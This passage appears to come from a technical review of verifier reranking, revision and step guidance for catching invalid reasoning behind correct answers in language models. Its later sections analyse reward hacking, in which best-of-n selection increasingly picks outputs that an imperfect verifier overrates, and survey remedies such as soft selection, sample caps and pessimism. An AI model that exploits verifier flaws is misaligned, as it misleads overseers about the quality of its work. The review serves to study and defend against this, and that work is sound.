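| GPT-4o-mini | 2 points | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 points | 3 points |

Bourigault's text gives a range of 4 to 7 points for reranking, but the published table lists 3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reranking beats revision for every model but needs eight traces instead of two.

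The gains are probably small because a model that reverses a force in one trace tends to reverse it in the next, so validity varies far more between questions than between samples for the same question. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 28 always get a valid trace, 64 never do, and the other 8 get one a quarter of the time. A single sample then gives a valid trace for 30 questions on average. With eight samples, about 35 questions get at least one valid trace, and with sixteen, about 36 do. This invented mixture also reproduces the shape of Bourigault's curve, which rises most between one and four samples and is flat by sixteen.

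The verifier may cause some of the recurring failures. If its keyword rule misclassifies the correct description of a particular scene, it will reject every correct trace for that question, and further sampling won't help. The measured gain also depends on which verifier measured it. Only a trace that passes every rule can score 7.0, so choosing by rule score will always select a passing trace if the eight samples include one. If a stricter verifier then measured validity, some of the chosen traces would fail, and the gain would be small partly because the two verifiers disagree.

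Two reference points would help to separate these explanations: the accuracy of choosing at random, and the share of questions with at least one correct sample, which is the most any selection method can achieve. *TrajSelector* (2025), which compares selection methods on competition mathematics, reports both. Its random-choice accuracy stays at about 45% to 46% whether the model writes 16 solutions or 32, so extra samples do not improve accuracy without a way of choosing between them. Bourigault's curve starts from a single sample, which is equivalent to a random choice, but the preprint gives no upper limit based on human labels. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the models rarely wrote valid traces or the verifier overlooked them, as the verifiers in the video test often did.

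If failures recur, the samples need to be more varied. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) does this by returning to one step of an existing trace and continuing differently from there. It chooses the step using a score that divides a measure of the model's uncertainty by the step's position, which favours early steps because more of the trace depends on them. The first alternative the researchers accepted had an average rank just below four, compared with nearly seven for steps picked at random. Simpler measures of uncertainty or position worked about as well. In a physical trace, the equivalent would be to resample an uncertain reading of the picture before the model bases a prediction on it.

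### Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Bourigault gives a fuller comparison for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracy and HIR, show the share of all answers in each group.

| Method | Correct answers | HIR | Correct with invalid trace | Correct with valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 42% | 42% | 18% | 24% |
| One revision with feedback | 44% | 37% | 16% | 28% |
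| Rules reranker, $k=8$ | 43% | 34% | 15% | 28% |
| Rules and LLM judge, $k=8$ | 44% | 30% | 13% | 31% |

Accuracy stays between 42% and 44%, so the lower HIR doesn't come from losing correct answers. The share of answers that are both correct and backed by a valid trace rises with every method. By this measure, one revision does as well as reranking eight traces with the rules, and generates about a quarter as much text.

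These percentages come from small counts. If the comparison used the 244 examples that Bourigault lists for open models, the base model gave about 43 correct answers with an invalid trace, the rules reranker about 36, and the combined reranker about 32. With roughly 100 correct answers, an HIR of 42% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. All the methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but Bourigault doesn't publish one. The drop to 30% is more convincing than the drop to 34%, but it relies on a judge whose extra objections nobody has audited separately.

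### Checks that need the answer key

A verifier can use an answer key in an experiment but not in deployment. Bourigault writes that reranking uses the same verifier outputs as the evaluation, and some of those outputs depend on stored data about the scene.

| Check | What it needs besides the trace | Available in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| Format, listed objects, contradictory relations, plausible ranges | Nothing | Yes |
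| Values within 1% of the correct ones | Correct values for the scene | No |
| Expected words for the type of problem | Type of problem, e.g. pulley or lens | Only if something identifies the type first |
| Direction of force and effect, order of events | Nothing | Yes |
| Agreement between answer and trace | Nothing | Yes |
| LLM judge | Question, and optionally the correct answer | Yes, if it doesn't get the answer |

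The comparison with correct values matters most. Suppose seven of eight traces misread the 4-newton rope as pulling with 6 newtons, and one reads it correctly. A verifier with the stored value can pick out the correct trace. Without that value, a reranker might keep any of the eight, because 6 newtons doesn't violate the other rules. In Bourigault's results, the rules reranker raised the share of valid initial states from 46% to 52%, and stored values may account for much of that gain. Revision has the same problem, because feedback that a value is wrong gives the model information it couldn't get from its own trace.

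Bourigault doesn't say how many examples had stored values, or whether the judge saw the correct answer during reranking. The small change in accuracy suggests that the answer had little influence. A judge that simply favoured correct answers should have raised accuracy by more than 2 points, unless wrong answers recur almost as often as invalid traces. Rerunning the reranker without stored values would show how much of its benefit remains in ordinary use.

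### Evidence from human raters

Reranking is older than the models Bourigault tests. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) with models from the GPT-3 family on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They trained their verifier only on whether each solution had reached the correct final answer, so in principle it could learn to approve bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

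Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested whether that happens. They measured what they call trace error, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. This is HIR for mathematics. In one of their examples, a boat takes on 0.2 litres of water for every foot it travels. The model calculates that the boat takes on 1.6 litres over 80 feet, then gives the correct answer of 16.

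The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions and sampled 96 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1. As a baseline, they took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. They then replaced this vote with two scorers, one trained on final answers, following Cobbe and colleagues, and the other on human labels for individual steps.

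With $r(y_i)$ as the score of solution $y_i$, the method first chooses the answer with the highest total score and then the best solution that reaches it:

$$f^{*}=\arg\max_f \sum_{i:\,\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=f} r(y_i), \qquad y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_i:\,\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=f^{*}} r(y_i)$$

For example, suppose three solutions give the answer 3 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while a fourth gives the answer 5 and scores 0.9. The chosen answer is 3 because its scores total 1.2, and the user sees the solution that scored 0.5. Bourigault's basic method would have kept the solution that scored 0.9.

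To judge the resulting traces, human annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. More than one annotator labelled each solution, and the sample for each system was 200 problems on which its final answer was correct.

| How the solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong final answers | Trace error (average of raters) | Trace error if both raters must object | Trace error if one objection is enough |
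|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Scorer trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

The raters often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.34, and Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong step behind a correct answer can be hard to recognise. But both scorers reduce trace error by more than half however one counts the raters' objections. This is stronger evidence for reranking than Bourigault's, for two reasons. People judged the selected traces, so the improvement isn't limited to the scores of the verifier that selected them. The baseline also had 96 samples to draw on, so additional sampling can't explain the scorers' advantage.

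The scorer trained only on final answers detected wrong steps almost as well as the one trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a correct answer. In the block question, a false direction does not change the size of the acceleration, so training on final answers would do little to make a scorer penalise it.

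The results of selection also depended on how the model was trained to reason. A model trained with rewards for correct final answers, without worked solutions, had a trace error of 19.8% under the majority vote, and the scorer reduced this only to 12.4%.

A system can withhold its answer when none of the sampled traces is good. When Uesato and colleagues withheld answers for the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Bourigault's procedure always returns a trace, even if all eight have failed, although it could use the same scores to warn the user that none passed.

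### Step scorers since 2022

Lightman and colleagues (2023) expanded the approach based on human step labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), later methods replaced the annotators with cheaper sources of labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model continue from a step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads ordinary language. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that scoring steps improves mathematical reasoning, although Uesato and colleagues had reported a similar result the year before.

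These scorers don't transfer easily. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on mathematics harder than the GSM8K and MATH collections, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better. PRO-Step adds that most of the research covers formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is correct. PRO-Step itself covers answering questions from retrieved documents, where a step must also match its source. Similarly, a step in a physical trace must be logically correct and match the picture. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility where possible, which favours rules like Bourigault's if they can cover enough of the physics.

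How a scorer combines step scores also affects whether it catches a single false claim. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages them, while *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them. Suppose one trace has nine steps that score 0.95 and one almost certainly false step that scores 0.1, and another has ten steps that score 0.85. Averaging ranks the trace with the false step higher (0.865 to 0.85), while multiplying ranks it lower (about 0.06 to 0.20). Multiplying is better for hidden inconsistency, where one impossible claim is enough to make a trace invalid.

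### Repairing a flagged trace

A system can also flag a bad trace and try again, instead of choosing among complete traces. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measures how often this helps and how often it harms, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, on 1,319 GSM8K problems. The study counts a trace as wrong when its final answer is wrong, so it measures accuracy rather than hidden inconsistency.

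Suppose a detector flags $N$ traces, and a share $q$ of them are wrong. A retry repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and damages a share $d$ of the correct ones. If the retry always replaces the original, the number of correct answers changes by

$$\Delta = N\left(qr-(1-q)d\right)$$

This is positive only if $q > d/(r+d)$. Hegde's detector flagged 540 traces, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct. The retries repaired 58 of the wrong ones (12.3%) and damaged 50 of the correct ones (74.6%), for a net gain of 8 problems. At these rates, the break-even precision is 85.9%, and the detector's precision was 87.6%.

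Only about a quarter of the flagged correct traces were still correct after the retry. That is close to the model's normal accuracy of 27.8%, which shows that the retry was practically a fresh attempt. Most wrong traces gave the retry nothing useful to keep, since at most 16% of them had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable false equation. Even with a perfect detector, the same number of retries would have raised the number of solved problems by only about 66.

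Checking the arithmetic would also have missed most errors. In 67.1% of the failures, every equation was true, but the model had followed the wrong plan. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3, which serves no purpose here, then calculated correctly and reached $82 instead of $18.

To catch such errors, Hegde treats the trace as a program and tests it on a changed question. When the price of an egg is raised from $2 to $5, the steps in the trace give $205, but the model answered $450 when asked the new question. The mismatch means that either the trace doesn't describe what the model does on the new question or the model has made another mistake.

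The test applied to 847 traces with a usable first answer. Those that passed were correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall, but the test also rejected 45.5% of correct traces. Passing is therefore stronger evidence that a trace is correct than failing is that it is wrong. The test also misses errors that the model repeats when the numbers change, and reranking fails on the same kind of error.

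Using the test to choose between the original and the retry gained 15 problems instead of 8. Neither gain was statistically significant. Keeping the original as a candidate is still a sensible precaution, because a false alarm then does harm only if the retry also looks better.

Bourigault's revision results look more favourable, since accuracy rose from 42% to 44% and HIR fell from 42% to 37%. The models are stronger, and the feedback on their faults is specific and may draw on the answer key. But Bourigault reports only the net change, so it is unclear how many valid traces the revision spoiled. The verifier's audited precision of 84% would fall just short of Hegde's break-even point, though a model that repairs more traces and spoils fewer would break even at a lower precision.

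### Guiding the model as it writes

Reranking can't recover a good trace that the model never writes. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore bring in the verifier earlier. Their method has the model propose one step at a time and accepts a proposal with probability

$$w = (V\,\hat Q)^{\alpha}$$

Here $V$ is a verifier's estimate of how likely the step is to be correct, $\hat Q$ is a second model's estimate of how likely a continuation from there is to reach the correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the two estimates have. A step with $V = 0.9$ and $\hat Q = 0.8$ has a 72% chance of acceptance when $\alpha$ is 1, but about 4% when $\alpha$ is 10. If the method rejects five proposals, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher $w$. It builds five complete traces in this way and returns their most common answer.

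The second estimate is necessary because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to a solution. For example, a model that only restates the problem makes no error, so $V$ stays high.

The researchers tested the method on five collections of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and the verifier 7 billion.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated per question | Estimated computation (trillions of operations) |
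|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Most common answer of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Guidance at each step, $\alpha=10$ | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Guidance gained 3.7 points over weighted voting with about the same amount of text. Both methods need far more compute than a simple vote because the verifier is larger than the model it checks. Bourigault's rules need almost no compute, but the LLM judge needs about as much as the verifier.

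Guidance also makes the system more dependent on the verifier. A stricter method that always kept the partial traces with the best step scores averaged 46.0%, slightly worse than a single sample. It helped on MATH, the source of the verifier's training problems, but hurt on science and common-sense questions. Uesato and colleagues had seen a smaller drop in early experiments, where choosing after every step raised the rate of wrong answers by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with choosing among complete solutions.

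Fadeeva and colleagues measure only final answers, so we don't know whether guidance makes traces more valid. The estimate $\hat Q$ might even make them less valid, because it rewards any route to the correct answer, including one with a false step. Bourigault's template would allow a safer form of guidance, in which the verifier checks the initial state before the model predicts the change. A model that had misread a rope could then correct the reading before using it. However, Bourigault applies the verifier only to finished traces.

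## How selection fails when the verifier is imperfect

If the verifier used for reranking passes some invalid traces, drawing more samples can improve the selected trace only up to a fixed limit, and under some conditions it makes the trace worse.

### The ceiling with a pass/fail verifier

Suppose a share $v$ of a model's traces is valid, and the verifier passes valid traces at rate $t$ and invalid ones at rate $f$. (These letters had other meanings in the correction formula above.) Then $vt$ of all traces are valid and pass, while $(1-v)f$ are invalid and pass. A trace chosen because it passed is therefore valid with probability

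$$\frac{vt}{vt+(1-v)f}$$

The number of samples, $k$, doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more traces makes it more likely that at least one passes, but a passing trace is no more likely to be valid when $k = 16$ than when $k = 2$.

Suppose $v$ is 0.30 and $t$ is 0.85. If the verifier misses 22% of invalid traces, as Bourigault's did in the human audit, $f$ is 0.22 and the ceiling is about 62%. If it misses 83%, as the rules did on held-out perturbations, the ceiling is about 31%, barely above the original 30%. With $f = 0.22$, selection gives a valid trace 56% of the time with four samples and 61.5% with eight, so sampling beyond eight adds almost nothing.

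Selection multiplies the odds that a trace is valid by $t/f$. In the first case the odds start at 3 to 7 and grow by a factor of 3.9. To reach a ceiling of 95% with the same model, the verifier would have to pass fewer than 2% of invalid traces.

The formula assumes a pass/fail verifier, independent samples, and the same $v$ for every question. Recurring failures lower the ceiling. In the previous section's invented mixture, where 64 of 100 questions never get a valid trace, the average ceiling is about 33% even with $f = 0.22$.

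### When more samples do harm

Extra samples at worst don't help with a pass/fail verifier, but they can make selection worse when the verifier gives graded scores. As the number of samples grows, the top-scoring trace is more likely to be one that the verifier scores too highly.

Suppose 30% of traces are valid and score 7. Another 69% are invalid and score 4.5, but the last 1% are invalid and score 9 because of a flaw in the verifier. Reranking selects a valid trace if the sample contains at least one valid trace and no overrated one, which has probability $0.99^k - 0.69^k$:

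| Samples ($k$) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected trace is valid | 30% | 73% | 88% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

At first, extra samples mostly help by adding a valid trace to a set that had none. After about ten samples, they mostly add an invalid trace that the verifier scores too highly. The average score of the selected trace rises throughout. This verifier would also look excellent in an ordinary test, since it ranks a valid trace above an invalid one in 69 of 70 pairs.

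Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured the rise and fall for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). True quality is hard to measure over thousands of samples, so they used a fixed "gold" scorer instead and trained proxy scorers on the gold scorer's preferences. As best-of-n selection used more samples, the gold score of the selected response rose and then fell.

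### The possible courses of true quality

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when such a drop must occur. They replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the model's own outputs, so that $u = 0.99$ means that the output scores higher than 99% of them. They assume independent samples, no tied scores and a bounded measure of true quality. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$, the expected true quality of the best of $k$ is

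$$V(k) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,k\,u^{k-1}\,du$$

The factor $k\,u^{k-1}$ is the probability density of the highest of $k$ percentiles. As $k$ grows, it concentrates near $u = 1$, so the result depends more and more on the few outputs with the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four courses, according to whether true quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the range:

| Course | True quality as $k$ grows | At the lowest scores, $Q$ | At the highest scores, $Q$ |
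|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the start | Falls | Falls |

In the second course, the value of $k$ at the peak is the hacking threshold. It is the point where the derivative of $V$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + k\ln u)\,u^{k-1}\,du = 0$$

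The conditions in the table are only approximate for whole numbers of samples. If $Q$ peaks very low in the range, the threshold lies below one sample, so even adding a second sample does harm.

$V$ can turn more than once even when true quality is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues claim it can't. Suppose that traces are valid only if they score between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Selection then yields a valid trace 45% of the time with one sample, 75% with four, 2% with 100 and 63% with 10,000, so $V$ turns twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the narrower result, in *Whether or Where?*, that $V$ can't turn more often than $Q$ does. The four courses therefore cover every case in which $Q$ turns at most once.

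### What the model rarely writes

How much selection can gain also depends on how often the model produces good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this as coverage, which compares the model's probabilities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with those of an ideal policy $\pi^{*}$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

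If the ideal policy produces only the model's valid traces, in the same proportions as the model does, $C$ is $1/v$. This is about 3.3 when 30% of traces are valid and 1,000 when 0.1% are. A lower $C$ means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues measure the verifier's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its score and true quality on the model's ordinary outputs. Once $k$ is large enough relative to $C$, the expected loss compared with the ideal policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

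$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{k} + \sqrt{k\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the highest possible quality. The first term shrinks with more samples because a good output is more likely to be among them. The second grows because a larger sample contains more outputs on which the verifier is badly wrong. Since $k$ controls both terms, reducing one increases the other.

This is an upper bound, so quality need not fall on every task. But Huang and colleagues also construct problems with good coverage on which the loss does grow with $\sqrt{k}$. For every $k$, there is a problem on which best-of-n loses at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible guarantee for any method is on the order of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

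Best-of-n does better when the ideal policy never makes any output vastly more likely than the model does. This holds if every output is either right or wrong and the ideal policy keeps only the right ones, in which case best-of-n with a well-chosen $k$ is close to optimal. Verdicts of valid or invalid are also binary, so for hidden inconsistency the main difficulty may be choosing $k$ when the verifier's error is unknown.

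### Competition between the highest scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect responses one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The second sample helps if $\mu_c > \mu_w$, because a correct response then usually beats an incorrect one. With very many samples, the group whose scores vary more wins, because its maximum rises faster. True quality therefore rises and then falls if correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread. The two maxima draw level at roughly

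$$k^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose valid traces average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and invalid traces average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. Then $k^{*}$ is about 7. If the standard deviation for invalid traces is 1.5 instead, $k^{*}$ is nearly 3,000. A small change in the spread can determine whether overoptimization matters in practice. The formula is only a large-sample approximation of the peak, and it leaves out the share of correct responses.

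Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the distribution of the verifier's errors. They first assume that a score equals true quality plus an error independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, more samples keep helping. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gains level off. If extreme errors are much more common, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the selected output ends up no better than a random one. If the errors instead vary most for bad outputs, the selected output can be worse than a random one, even when the errors are normally distributed.

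Bourigault's rule scores don't fit these models well, because they can't exceed 7.0 and many traces share the same score. Once one sampled trace scores 7.0, further traces can only tie with it. If ties are broken randomly, the rules reranker therefore behaves much like a pass/fail verifier at large $k$, and its performance should level off.

### How often selection fails in practice

Gui and colleagues examined how common such failures are, using public collections of 32 responses per question, scored by 13 trained reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they calculated the tail excess, which is the average correctness of the four highest-scoring responses minus that of all 32. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse than average.

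Six combinations of scorer and task had a negative value, all on a code-writing task. With the scorer Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Three other scorers reduced accuracy from the second sample onward, and one of them, InternLM2-7B, had reduced it by 17.1 points at 32 samples. The other tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions, had no negative values. Selecting from a few dozen samples therefore often works, but it can fail badly for particular combinations of scorer and task.

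A separate test shows how sensitive a scorer can be to its input. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored each answer together with its question, accuracy did not decline significantly as the number of samples grew. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6.0 points lower at 256. Masking the question while keeping the usual input format caused no significant decline, so the change of format, rather than the missing information, may have caused the failure.

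Verifiers that simulate physical events can fail in the same way. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into commands for a simulated robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced three errors into the verifier's simulation: noise in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too strongly, and an arm that responded too weakly. They tested 60 task cases ten times each.

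| Setting | Samples | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, accurate simulation | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, average of the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

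Across all cases combined, selection with a faulty verifier still helped, though it removed far fewer violations than selection with an accurate simulation. Khattar and colleagues chose the last two rows because they show large declines, and the soda result comes from only ten runs per setting. These rows show that selection can fail, but not how often.

A better-controlled comparison reused the same saved situations and candidate actions. A filter removed every action that the noisy verifier predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best predicted progress. The number of unsafe actions chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may be due to the researchers leaving out of the count situations in which none of the first 5 candidates passed the filter. But a filter based on the verifier's predictions can't remove unsafe actions that the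 verifier fails to detect.

### Softer selection and a cap on samples

The simplest remedy is to stop always taking the highest score. Soft best-of-n chooses trace $i$, with score $r_i$, at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, every trace is equally likely to be selected, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches best-of-n. For three traces that score 7, 4.5 and 4, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives selection probabilities of 88%, 7% and 4%, while a $\lambda$ of 0.2 gives 46%, 28% and 25%. The method doesn't always select an overrated trace with the top score, as best-of-n would, but it also selects the best trace less often.

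Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting, which can be either $\lambda$ or $k$, with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs with both verifier scores and true scores, converts the verifier scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which the estimated true quality stops rising. In one test, they made the verifier's scores wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

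In the robot study, soft selection from 75 candidates raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The best $\lambda$ differed between the three errors and was chosen on the same tasks used for these figures, so the figures are probably optimistic. Even so, 53.0% is slightly above the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with an accurate simulation. The difference may be chance, but a score based on only the next five steps is imperfect even when the simulation is accurate.

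A cap on $k$ also limits the damage and saves computation. Gui and colleagues used half the questions to calculate tail excess and, where it was negative, to choose a cap. They then measured the effect on the other half. In the six combinations with negative tail excess, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over selection from all 32 responses, and a form of soft selection produced the same gain. The average gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. Tail excess predicted almost perfectly where a cap would help, but so did the verifier's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs, with no significant difference between the two.

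Both methods need some outputs whose true quality is known. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need them. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to correct responses, and calculates $k^{*}$. The assumption fails when the verifier gives higher scores to a common kind of error than to correct responses, which is when a warning would be most useful. The rule would also be hard to apply to Bourigault's scores, which take only a few values.

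### Penalties for uncertain scores

Huang and colleagues designed a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much selection can favour any output. It gives each trace a weight

$$w_i = \max\left\{\frac{r_i-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

and sets $\lambda$ (here a cutoff) so that the weights average 1. The setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is. If four traces score 7, 4.5, 4.5 and 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the cutoff is 4 and the weights are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method then goes through samples in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example, the first trace has a 75% chance of being the one chosen. With a $\beta$ of 2, its chance falls to 50%.

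The method can make a trace at most about $R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the original model, however many samples it draws. A rare, overrated trace therefore stays fairly rare, whereas ordinary best-of-n becomes almost certain to select it as the number of samples grows. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$ the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and that the guarantee doesn't weaken as $k$ grows. Actual performance may still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level.

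The measured benefit depended on the verifier. Huang and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with four reward models and 8,192 samples per question:

| Reward model (parameters) | Change in accuracy, best-of-n | Change in accuracy, pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
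| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The changes are relative to the model's accuracy without selection. Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model, but a better reward model improved accuracy much more than either selection method did. The table uses the best $\beta$ for each case, which favours the pessimistic method. Many of the differences on this and two other collections weren't significant.

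Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each output that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network $P$ to predict the internal activations $T$ of the reward model, using ordinary responses from the language model. On unfamiliar responses, the network tends to predict badly, so its error serves as a penalty:

$$r_{\mathrm{cautious}} = r - \lambda\,\lVert P - T\rVert^2$$

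Training the network does not require correct answers. The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, and trained the network only on GSM8K. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples up to 512, then the accuracy at 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
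| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 9.6 points at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues highlight a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative figure that compares their method's peak with the reward model's final result. Comparing peaks, the gain is 3.3 points. On the other two datasets, including the reward model's score made selection worse.

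In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the absence of the answer format that correct solutions usually follow. The penalty helps if errors look unusual. But a model that habitually reverses the direction of a force produces invalid traces that look familiar, and the penalty would leave their scores almost unchanged. Bourigault's template also gives all traces a similar form, which removes one of the signs the penalty seems to rely on.

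### What a plateau at sixteen samples can show

Bourigault's reranking curve is flat by $k = 16$. Because the same verifier selects the traces and measures their validity, the curve can level off at the same height for very different verifiers. With independent samples, each of the two verifiers in the ceiling example would pass at least one trace for nearly every question by $k = 16$. Measured validity would be close to 100% for both, but true validity would be about 62% with one and 31% with the other.

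True validity could fall while the measured rate rises. Bourigault's scoring rule can rank a trace that invents a missing friction value above one that leaves it unspecified. As $k$ grows, selection would favour invented values more often, and the measured rate of valid changes would rise because abstentions count as failures.

A curve that is flat up to 16 samples is also weak evidence about what happens with more samples. Gui and colleagues show that if a flaw affects only the top share $\delta$ of scores, it can change the average outcome by at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$ on a scale from 0 to 1. For a flaw in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1.6 percentage points at 16 samples but 63 points at 1,000. To find out how true validity changes between 1 and 16 samples, people would have to label the traces selected at each $k$ without seeing the verifier's scores. Uesato and colleagues' raters judged selected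 solutions this way, but only for selection from 96 samples, so their results don't show where the improvement stopped.

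## Building and training on pairs that differ in one claim

Preference training is meant to correct a model's tendency to reverse forces, which reranking can't do. It requires pairs of valid and altered traces, which Bourigault generates with a program.

### From 200 valid traces to 3,200 pairs

The valid traces belong to the 200 synthetic scenarios, which are templates filled with numbers. A strict format check accepted 181 of the traces at first, and a script repaired field names and units in the other 19. The generator then makes 16 altered copies of each trace, which gives 3,200 pairs. It draws on 25 perturbation functions, of which Bourigault uses 15 for training and holds out 10 for testing. The generator discards a copy if the function changes nothing, for example because the program has no opposite listed for a direction.

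The functions cover the nine error categories that the verifier can label:

| Category | What the change does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Assigns a force or relation to a different object | 437 |
| State | Misstates the initial physical state | 437 |
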